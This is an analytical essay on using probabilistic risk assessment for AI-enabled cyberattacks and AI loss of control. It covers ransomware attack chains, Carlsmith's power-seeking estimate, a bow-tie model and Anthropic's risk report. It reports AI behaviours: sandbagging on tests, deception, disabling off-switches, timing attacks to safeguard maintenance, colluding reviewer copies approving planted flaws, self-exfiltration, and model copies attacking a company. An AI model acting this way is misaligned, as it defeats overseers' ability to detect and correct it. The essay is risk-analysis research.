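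This works only if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams that have read the same papers will tend to list the same hazards and miss the same ones. If 35 of their hazards matched instead of 20, the estimated total would be about 57, and the estimated number that both teams missed would fall from 30 to 2.

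## How well does PRA work when people use AI to attack?

Crimes that people already commit without AI are easier to list than the ways an AI system might cause harm by itself. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent broke into company networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The adversary was a person using the AI system as a tool, so the objections to PRA for terrorism apply directly.

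### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The most detailed attempt to quantify the risk from such attacks comes from the research group SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

1. Analysts choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. Cybersecurity offers about 560 combinations, most of them unrealistic or repetitive. The nine that remain range from an amateur sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing missile designs.
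2. They split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. They estimate these factors for a world where attackers have no useful AI.
4. They choose tests that show what an AI system can do.
5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with particular test results.
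6. A computer combines the estimates into a range for the expected yearly loss, which is the product of the four factors.

The analysts cover the chance of success in the most detail. They split it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or spreading between machines. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in its chain succeeds.

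An attacker may have more than one technique for carrying out a tactic. Suppose there are two ways into a network, which work 40 and 30 percent of the time. An attacker who can try both gets in with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 percent, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who has to commit to one, because a failed attempt would alert the target, can't do better than 40 percent. The method uses an OR gate for the first case and a CHOICE gate for the second.

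### One ransomware attack

In one of the nine scenarios, about ten criminals with $1 million in resources attack a business with 75 to 250 employees. They exploit a flaw in a public-facing web application, steal the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues give the following probabilities for the main steps without AI.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
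|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Run malicious code | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gain higher access rights | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Spread to other machines | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Encrypt the data | 0.80 | 0.109 |
| Get the victim to pay | 0.30 | 0.033 |

At most 11 percent of attempts end with encrypted data, and about 3 percent end with a payment. The true figures are somewhat lower because the table leaves out steps that succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

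If AI raises the first five probabilities to 0.70, 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.85, the chance of encrypting the data rises by 72 percent, from 0.109 to 0.187, even though no single step's probability rises by more than a fifth. If AI also increases the number of groups from 100 to 120 and each group's yearly attempts from 20 to 25, and each successful attack costs the victim $500,000, the expected yearly loss rises from $109 million to $281 million.

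Even an AI system that made all five steps certain to succeed would raise the chance of a successful attack only about ninefold. The number of attacks has no such limit, so errors in estimating it can distort the total much more.

### Asking experts what AI would change

Nobody has data that link an AI system's test score to a real gang's chance of breaking into a company. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate the link, using two sets of tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The analysts rank each set by difficulty and pick five tasks. For each task, they ask the experts what value a factor would have if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI system could reliably do.

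Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to assess the ransomware scenario took part. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first worked alone and gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then compared their reasons in an online discussion led by skilled forecasters, and revised their figures alone. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates, which can take up to a month of part-time work.

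The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Some answers also suggest inattention. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed the distance between that expert's guesses and the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were probably overconfident.

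Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice wrong probabilities in a scenario without AI. They falsified three of the 12, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

The computer then fits a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the mean of the curve is

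(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are limits fitted to the expert's range. If an expert thinks a group will most likely make 10 attempts a year, and the limits are 5 and 45, the mean is 15. The possibility of a very busy group raises the average above the best guess.

Each run of the simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert's curves, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly loss. Losses in a single year could fall well outside that range, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

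### Language models as experts

Recruiting nine experts for each scenario would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of experts for the other eight scenarios. They told it to answer as five different specialists, such as a threat intelligence analyst and a malware researcher, and averaged the answers.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 70 percent lower, their product is 97 percent lower. In some cases, the human experts predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

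The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less. In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, they predicted that the AI systems of 2025 would reduce the expected loss. They argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

Part of that reduction came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose that without AI a ransom has a 90 percent chance of being $1 million and a 10 percent chance of being $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert's estimate raises the typical ransom to $2 million to account for AI but leaves out the rare huge ones, the average falls to about $2 million.

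A real case also casts doubt on the espionage result. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The group evidently found AI useful, though this doesn't prove that AI made the group more successful.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. If AI systems help estimate AI risks, a capable system's answers might be biased in ways that nobody can check against real data. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated experts with human ones.

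### What the nine models found

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase, as AI can research victims and write personalised emails. Expected losses were higher still if AI was assumed to be able to do every task in both sets of tests.

In some scenarios the increases came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly from AI improving their chances of success or increasing the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a shortage of equipment to hold attackers back. The case of the criminal who attacked 17 organisations in a month suggests that these limits may be weaker than the experts thought, although one case can't establish a typical rate.

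The uncertainty generally grew with AI's abilities. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' average loss was above the middle half of their simulated results because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results for "current" AI describe systems that newer ones have since surpassed.

### A network that includes defences

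The nine models assume fixed defences. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they say the models could be extended to include those reactions.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network that includes defences from the start. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which an arrow between two variables means that the second one's probabilities depend on the first. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one attack. According to the workshop paper, Murray and colleagues' scenario method is meant to give operational detail and a yearly loss, while Jackson and colleagues' network is meant to represent the wider system of attackers, AI abilities and defences and show whether a threat has crossed a limit.

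An invented phishing example shows how it works. Whether criminals get into an employee's account depends on the quality of their messages and the strength of the company's email filter:

| Messages | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Expert-level | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the criminals' AI system can write expert-level messages, and half of companies have strong filters. The overall chance of a break-in is 0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.21. If new tests raise the 0.3 estimate to 0.8, the chance of a break-in rises to 0.345. If every company then installs a strong filter, it falls to 0.25.

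Analysts can also use the network to infer likely causes from an outcome. With the original figures, learning that a break-in succeeded raises the probability that the messages were expert-level from 0.3 to 0.58. The simpler networks of Murray and colleagues don't support most inferences of this kind, because they contain only what is needed to calculate the overall chance of success.

Like reactor analysts, Jackson and colleagues would start from expert opinion and update it with data. They would give more weight to opinions that experts hold more confidently.

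But the tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten others, each with two possible states, needs 1,024 rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each row.

### Why the network can't contain a loop

Criminals respond to filters and companies respond in turn, but a Bayesian network doesn't allow arrows in both directions to represent this.

Suppose criminals send phishing messages with probability 0.9 if a company's filter is weak and 0.2 if it is strong. The company has a strong filter with probability 0.8 if criminals are phishing and 0.1 if they aren't. In a Bayesian network, arrows point to each variable from the variables it depends on. The network calculates the probability of each combination by multiplying the probabilities of its variables, each given the variables that point to it. Here the four products are 0.16, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.09, which add up to 0.51, but the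 probabilities of all possible combinations must add up to 1. The calculation only works if the arrows never form a loop, and here they do because phishing and the filter depend on each other.

An analyst can get around this by giving each month its own variables, so that the filter in one month depends on the phishing in the month before. If the company starts with a weak filter, the chance of phishing is 0.90 in the first month, 0.39 in the second and 0.64 in the third, swings that a single snapshot would miss.

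Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it requires estimating many more numbers. It also assumes that each side reacts in a fixed way, so the criminals in the example respond to this month's filter but don't plan around next month's. An analyst who wants to account for planning ahead needs to model the criminals' decisions, for example with adversarial risk analysis.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

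Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps also requires accounting for how the steps depend on each other, which Touzet and colleagues say published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook. According to the workshop paper, most current models assume independence. The number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten, and including them in a model can add more uncertainty than it removes.

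Suppose an attack has five steps. Each step succeeds with probability 0.2 against the half of companies that are well defended and 0.8 against the half that are poorly defended. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives a 3 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. The true figure is 16 percent, because nearly all the successes come from the poorly defended half.

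Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error by asking experts for the chance of each step *given* that the previous one succeeded. An expert following this instruction would give 0.5 for the first step in the example and 0.68 for the second, since an attacker who gets past the first is probably facing a weak company. It is unclear whether people can do this reliably for a whole chain. The experts also have to combine several uses of the same tactic into one figure, which Murray and colleagues recognise is difficult.

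AI itself makes the steps of an attack dependent on one another, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The method partly accounts for this by basing its estimates for the steps on the same tests. But if those tests underestimate the system, the estimates for every step will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility, which includes the AI system deliberately underperforming, to outweigh every other uncertainty once the models include it. A strategic AI system could therefore distort the risk estimate even when the attacker is human.

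### When attackers change their method

The yearly loss in these models has the same form as the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. The number of attackers and their attempts make up the threat, the chain of steps is the vulnerability, and the damage is the consequence. The critics objected that these factors affect one another, especially when a defender blocks an attacker's preferred route.

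Within a scenario, the models partly account for attackers switching methods. With an OR gate, closing the better of the two ways into the network reduces the attacker's chance from 58 percent to 30 percent, rather than to zero. Broad steps can have a similar effect, because an expert estimating whether a state will get in by any means will probably consider several routes. A CHOICE gate is riskier, because the analyst must decide how likely the attacker is to pick each technique. An analyst who keeps those probabilities fixed when defences change makes the same mistake as DHS.

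The models don't let attackers switch between scenarios. Murray and colleagues deliberately avoid steps whose outcome would send attackers down a different path. They also acknowledge that the number of attackers in the models doesn't depend on the chance of success, although better odds should attract more of them.

This strongly affects estimates of a defence's value. Suppose 100 groups make 2,000 ransomware attempts a year through flawed web applications, as in the example without AI. Faster software updates cut the chance of getting in from 0.60 to 0.15, so the chance of encrypting the data falls from 0.109 to 0.027. But the groups could log in with stolen passwords instead, and their chance of success would then be 0.08.

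| What the groups do | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Attack web applications, before the updates | 218 |
| Keep attacking web applications | 55 |
| Half switch to stolen passwords | 107 |
| All switch to stolen passwords | 160 |

In a model without switching, the updates produce a 75 percent reduction. If all the groups switch, the reduction is 27 percent. Some groups might give up instead, and the model would then underestimate the benefit. A cautious defender could use the figure of 160 without predicting how many groups will switch, because it is the worst case for the two routes as long as the number of attempts stays the same.

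The same weakness matters less when the models are used to predict the effect of better AI, so those predictions are more believable than predictions about a change in security. The experts estimated the number of attackers separately for each level of AI ability, so they could allow for criminals who join because AI has made attacks easier. They didn't make separate estimates for each level of defence.

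Brown and Cox's objection about secret research also applies. In several scenarios, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers' research on possible targets is certain to succeed, and expect any improvement from AI to show up in later steps. This simplification is reasonable if experts remember to raise the probabilities of those later steps. But better research could also lead attackers to choose different targets, and raising probabilities in the same chain of steps can't represent that change.

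### More evidence than terrorism offers

Ransomware groups are easier to model than terrorists in two respects. They mostly want money, so an analyst can compare attack routes by expected profit. They also attack often, so an analyst who overlooks a switch to stolen passwords should see it in later incident reports and can correct the model. LockBit, a ransomware service, was involved in about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023.

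The reports have gaps, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims may hide successful attacks. The figures also go out of date quickly. The average payment to criminals using LockBit fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the service. Another group, Cl0p, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it.

Analysts can test forecasts of frequent attacks, which DHS could not do with its bioterrorism assessment. One of the ransomware models predicts that each group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can do every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If the firms see no such increase, that will be evidence against the model. If they do see one, analysts will still have to work out how much of it AI caused, because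 defences and criminals' methods will also have changed.

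## Can PRA estimate the risk that an AI system acts against the people in charge of it?

In the cyberattack models, a person decides to attack and the AI system makes the attack easier, so analysts can start from records of real gangs. No such records exist for an AI system acting on a large scale against its own developer or operator. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no historical analogues and no counterpart to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that supplied the steps for the cyberattack models. Even so, people have been trying to model this risk for about ten years, first with diagrams and later with numbers.

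### A fault tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than humans in all respects. They considered one route to it, in which people build a "seed" system that then improves itself again and again. Six conditions must all hold:

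1. Self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds a seed system.
3. Containment fails.
4. People try to give the system safe goals and fail, or don't try.
5. The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum marked where interventions such as review boards for risky research could help. They gave no probabilities because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research.

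They were also unsure of some of the logic. They listed four types of safety measure that designers could build into the seed system, including a catch-all for types they hadn't thought of. They didn't know whether one working measure would be enough or all four were needed, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, the designers fail about 6 percent of the time when one working measure is enough and about 94 percent of the time when all four are needed.

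The tree also mixes accidents with decisions. A coding error can defeat a safeguard, but so can a system that tricks its guards or pretends to malfunction until somebody switches the containment off. A fault tree can include both, but it can't be used to work out when a system would choose to trick anyone. The sixth condition, that the system is not deterred, depends entirely on the system's reasoning. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage over humanity. If Bostrom is right, the sixth condition always holds, and the tree contains one fewer point at which people could prevent the catastrophe.

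### Six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do.

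| Step, given the steps before | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
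| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5 percent. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable and, in May 2022, raised it to more than 10 percent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 percent, for example from 0.40 to 0.46, is enough to double the product to about 10 percent.

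Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would be working against the people who want to stop it. The fourth and fifth probabilities therefore concern the outcome of a contest between AI systems and humans, which Carlsmith had to estimate directly, much as the experts on the DHS assessment had to estimate what terrorists would choose. But Carlsmith's estimate had a more modest purpose than the DHS assessment. It was mainly meant to lay out an argument so that people could say which step they rejected.

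Open Philanthropy then asked several reviewers for their own probabilities for the six steps. Their overall estimates varied enormously, with a median of about 9 percent. Some reviewers declined to answer because they didn't accept the steps.

### Replacing each number with a range

Modellers later rebuilt Carlsmith's chain as an interactive program. For each step, they fitted a range to the spread of the reviewers' answers, and the program drew random values from these ranges. When they started with Carlsmith's numbers and widened the ranges, the median result fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. One writer had already concluded from a similar calculation that the risk was lower than people thought.

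The modellers showed that knowing less about a danger doesn't make it smaller. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of exactly 0.6. The product is 4.7 percent. If the assessor instead thinks each probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the others, the product still averages 4.7 percent. Its median is only 2 percent, because a few very high results pull the average up. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the assessor needs the average. The median also depends on how the assessor words the question. If the assessor assumes that catastrophe will happen *unless* people solve all six of a set of problems, widening the ranges raises the median.

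### Do long chains mislead?

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk distrust chains like Carlsmith's. Sceptics say that arguments with many abstract steps have a poor record, even when nobody can find the faulty step. People who think the risk is high say that such chains make the estimate too low.

The second complaint is partly psychological. If an assessor feels uncomfortable giving any step a probability above 0.9, ten practically certain steps will multiply to about 35 percent. An assessor can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, an AI system might gain power entirely by legitimate means, without first causing $1 trillion of damage, and people who discussed the rebuilt model thought the damage step fitted such cases badly.

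The same people had trouble with conditional probabilities. To estimate the fourth step, an assessor has to consider every scenario in which the first three hold. In some, earlier accidents have made governments more alert. In others, well-behaved AI systems help with defence, or a dangerous system appears too quickly for anyone to react. The single figure of 0.65 has to be an average across all these scenarios.

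An assessor can check for some of these problems by using a shorter chain. The probabilities of Carlsmith's last three steps multiply to 0.25. Suppose the person who estimated them is also asked directly for the chance that humanity permanently loses power once the first three steps have happened, and answers 0.6. At least one of the two estimates is wrong, and the person can look for the reason. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures, because differences between their results show which assumptions matter most. They also warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

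Carlsmith replies to sceptics that people who try to influence the future are making bets about it whether or not they write down a forecast. It is hard to argue that an unexplained guess of 5 percent is more reliable than six guesses that others can inspect. This supports using the chain of guesses to organise a disagreement, but it gives no reason to trust the second digit of the resulting probability, or perhaps even the first.

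### A bow-tie diagram for loss of control

In June 2026, researchers published a numerical assessment that looks much more like an engineer's PRA. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right at one unwanted event, here humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The central values are as follows.

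| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Deception about its goals | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Goals that people can no longer correct | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Disabled off-switches | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.022 |
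| Misuse by people | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.025 |

The products add up to about 12 percent. When the researchers gave each input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation 1,000 times, the median chance of losing control was 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range from 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

That range is surprisingly narrow for a forecast that runs to 2070. It is narrow because the researchers assumed that all the inputs vary independently, so high values for some are usually offset by low values for others. But some barriers appear several times. "Scalable alignment techniques", meaning methods for keeping very capable systems to their intended goals, protect against three of the six threats, and the simulation used a separate random value for each. If the techniques turn out worse than expected, they will presumably be worse against all three. Setting every input in the table to the optimistic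 end of its range gives 4 percent, and setting them all to the pessimistic end gives 30 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their model may underestimate failures that happen together.

There is little evidence for the inputs. The researchers say they found no direct figure for many of them and had to infer one. They based the 0.60 chance that an AI system escapes from an isolated computer partly on games in which a person played the AI and tried to talk another person into letting it out. Several inputs draw on Carlsmith's estimates and on surveys of experts, so the result's agreement with expert estimates, which the researchers point out, is weak support for it.

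The right side of the diagram has a more obvious mistake. The researchers rated the severity of six consequences, reduced each rating for barriers that might soften the consequence, and reported an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost. They took this as a sign that the barriers work. But their formula had already multiplied the figure by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor, it would be about 14, which is off the scale because they added up the scores for all six consequences.

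### Which links can an assessor test?

All three models combine very different kinds of links. To cause serious harm, an AI system needs the necessary capability and access. It must also attempt the harm, which depends on its propensity, and do so when the safeguards fail.

Capability is the easiest factor to test, as long as the system is trying to do well. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. If a coding agent can hide a flaw in software in 30 percent of tries, analysts have reason to go on to estimate the risk.

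People can limit access by design. An agent without the password for the payroll system can't change anybody's salary unless it gets the password some other way. This link still needs a probability, since the system's actual permissions may differ from the ones people believe they granted. The internet connection that Anthropic left open during its tests is an example.

Tests can also measure propensity, unless the system is strategic and recognises them.

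Timing is easy to overlook because an ordinary PRA averages each safeguard's failures over time. In the running example, safeguards A and B each fail once in 100 demands, so both fail together once in 10,000. Suppose A fails only because engineers take it down for maintenance one percent of the time. A fire or a faulty pump is no more likely during maintenance, but an AI system that knows the schedule can wait until only B is working. Its chance of getting past both is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, although nobody has changed either safeguard.

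### Assuming that the system tries

Conditional risk is the risk if the system makes an attempt. To calculate it, the assessor sets the probability of an attempt to 1 and estimates the probabilities of the remaining steps, so the system's propensity doesn't affect the result. If an attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both safeguards, the risk from a single opportunity is at most 1 in 10,000, however likely the system is to make an attempt.

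The assessor still has to estimate how many attempts the system could make. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and nobody notices the failures, a system that tries 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company withdraws the system after the first failure, the overall chance stays close to 1 in 10,000. The calculation must also use the safeguards' performance at the moment the system would choose to act, which may be much worse than their average performance.

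Even with those corrections, the method helps only while the other links are strong. In the next table, a company wants the overall risk from one opportunity to be no higher than 1 in 10,000. As the system becomes more capable, its chance of beating each safeguard rises.

| Chance of beating each safeguard | Chance of beating both | Highest acceptable chance that it tries | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
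| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.00012 | about 24,000 |

In the top row, the company doesn't need to know anything about the system's propensity. In the bottom row, the safeguards barely reduce the risk, so the company has to show that the system would hardly ever try. The last column uses the rule of three, which works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that can beat both safeguards nine times out of ten is probably also good at recognising tests, so the assessor would be relying on test results when they are hardest to trust.

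### Safeguards that fail together

The calculations so far leave out common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a flood or a mistake repeated on both machines, disables both safeguards. One way to include them is to assume that they make up a fixed share of each safeguard's failures, which engineers call the beta factor.

Suppose it is 10 percent. Each safeguard still fails with probability 0.01, of which 0.001 comes from the shared cause and 0.009 from causes of its own. Both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately:

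0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times the original 0.0001. In the running example, where the starting event occurs 0.1 times a year, an accident would now happen about once in 9,000 years instead of once in 100,000.

The shared cause also limits how much extra safeguards help. If failures were independent, adding a third safeguard of the same quality would cut the chance that all fail from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. But if the shared cause disables all three, the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000. This differs from the earlier example, where the two pumps of the same make shared only an uncertain failure rate and still failed separately.

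AI safeguards are likely to have a large beta factor if a company builds them from the same model. For example, a company might have one copy of a model write software, a second copy review it, and a third check the review. The copies may all make the same mistake because they had the same training, even though they look like several layers of protection on a diagram. The four copies of Claude Opus 4.7 did this when they all attacked the same real company. Jackson and colleagues call the usual assumption that safeguards fail independently "rarely justified", and the beta factor is a simple way to avoid that assumption because it represents the shared failures with a single number.

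A company can estimate how likely two AI reviewers are to miss the same software fault through honest mistakes. It could plant 1,000 faults in a piece of software and have both reviewers look for them. If each misses 10 and their mistakes are independent, they will probably have no misses in common, because the expected overlap is 0.1 faults. If they miss six of the same faults, the estimated chance that both miss a given fault is 0.006, or 60 times what it would be if their mistakes were independent. Replacing one reviewer with another developer's model might reduce the overlap, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

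This test is less useful if the system that writes the software is strategic. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to hide a fault, and only one gets past both reviewers. A careless writer would use it about once in 1,000 faults. A strategic writer would look for it, and if the writer is a copy of the same model as the reviewers, it might be able to predict what they would miss. The beta factor measured on random faults would then be far too low. If the copies also share an unintended goal, a reviewer might notice the fault and approve it anyway. Randomly planted faults would not reveal this unless the reviewer approved those too.

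### Which safeguard matters most?

Engineers use importance measures to find out how much each part of a PRA contributes to the result. One measure recalculates the risk as if a part had failed. In the original example, if safeguard A has failed, the accident frequency rises from 0.00001 a year (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01) to 0.001 a year (0.1 × 0.01). The risk is 100 times as high, so A has a score of 100. Another measure assumes that the part never fails, which shows how much improving it could reduce the risk.

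Adding the shared cause changes the priorities.

| Change | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| None, with 10 percent of failures shared | 0.00011 |
| Take A out of service | 0.001 |
| Eliminate every failure that only A suffers | 0.0001 |
| Eliminate the shared cause | 0.000008 |

Making only A nearly perfect reduces the risk by about 7 percent, while removing the shared cause reduces it by more than 90 percent. For a company with two AI reviewers built from one model, the equivalent would be to spend money on making the reviewers different before improving either one.

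These ratios are useful when nobody knows a system's propensity, because the frequency of the starting event appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels out. A's score in the original example is 100 whether that event happens once in ten years or once in a thousand. If the event is an attempt by an AI system, an assessor can rank the safeguards without estimating how often the system would try. The ranking can still be wrong if removing a safeguard would make an attempt more likely, as it might with a strategic system.

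The bow-tie researchers ran a similar test, moving groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges. The starting chances of the six threats had the largest effect, moving the result between 8.2 and 17.9 percent. Among the groups of barriers they tested, alignment techniques had the largest effect. But they did not test limits on computing power and model size, which protect against three threats. If those limits fail completely, the total from the table rises from 12 to 21 percent, compared with 20 percent if the alignment techniques fail. The ranking partly reflects how many rows of the diagram the researchers happened to put each barrier in.

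Jackson and colleagues suggest such tests as a partial substitute for checking a model against real catastrophes. If the result hardly changes when one input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking stays the same whichever experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent, though it may still be wrong.

### A developer's estimate and an outside review

The most detailed company assessment of this risk is qualitative. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after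 the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The report describes eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately underperform in safety research, plant flaws in software to help a later model, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions inside a government. Anthropic also considers three kinds of misalignment, divides the risk from each into parts, and rates each part in words.

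| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Harm expected from it | Chance that nobody stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in some situations only | Low, taken together with the harm | Low, taken together with the likelihood | Low |

This is a PRA in outline, with the system's propensity in the first column. Anthropic justifies the "very low" in the middle row by saying that it has seen no such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) also cited experience with earlier models, as well as the difficulty of producing a model that is misaligned in a coherent or subtle way. For the bottom row, the company relies partly on its models' limited capabilities. A model would have to get many things right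 to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and Anthropic thinks its current models can't do that yet.

Much of the table depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to plan or act against their developer without leaving evidence that Anthropic would find. If the claim is true, the absence of evidence is reassuring, but if it is false, severe misalignment is more likely than Anthropic thinks and people are less likely to stop it, so the error works like a shared cause of failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 1 percent chance of severe misalignment and a 1 percent chance that nobody stops the harm, for a combined risk of 0.01 percent. If it is false, both chances are 30 percent and the combined risk is 9 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the claim should then put the overall risk at about 0.46 percent,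 which is 46 times the risk if the claim is true, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the claim is false.

Anthropic wrote that recent hacking incidents had made it less confident that it would notice serious misalignment. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of UK AISI's July test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's best guess was the same as Anthropic's, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

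The two organisations therefore agree on the rating, but for different reasons. METR's reason is stronger for the models it covers, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are. But it will also be the first to stop holding as AI improves. Shortly after the August report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released.

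## What decisions can the resulting numbers support?

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models as "low", and METR's best guess was the same. A rating like that may be enough for a company to choose which safeguard to improve next, but not for a regulator to decide whether the risk is below one in a million a year.

### How good does an estimate have to be?

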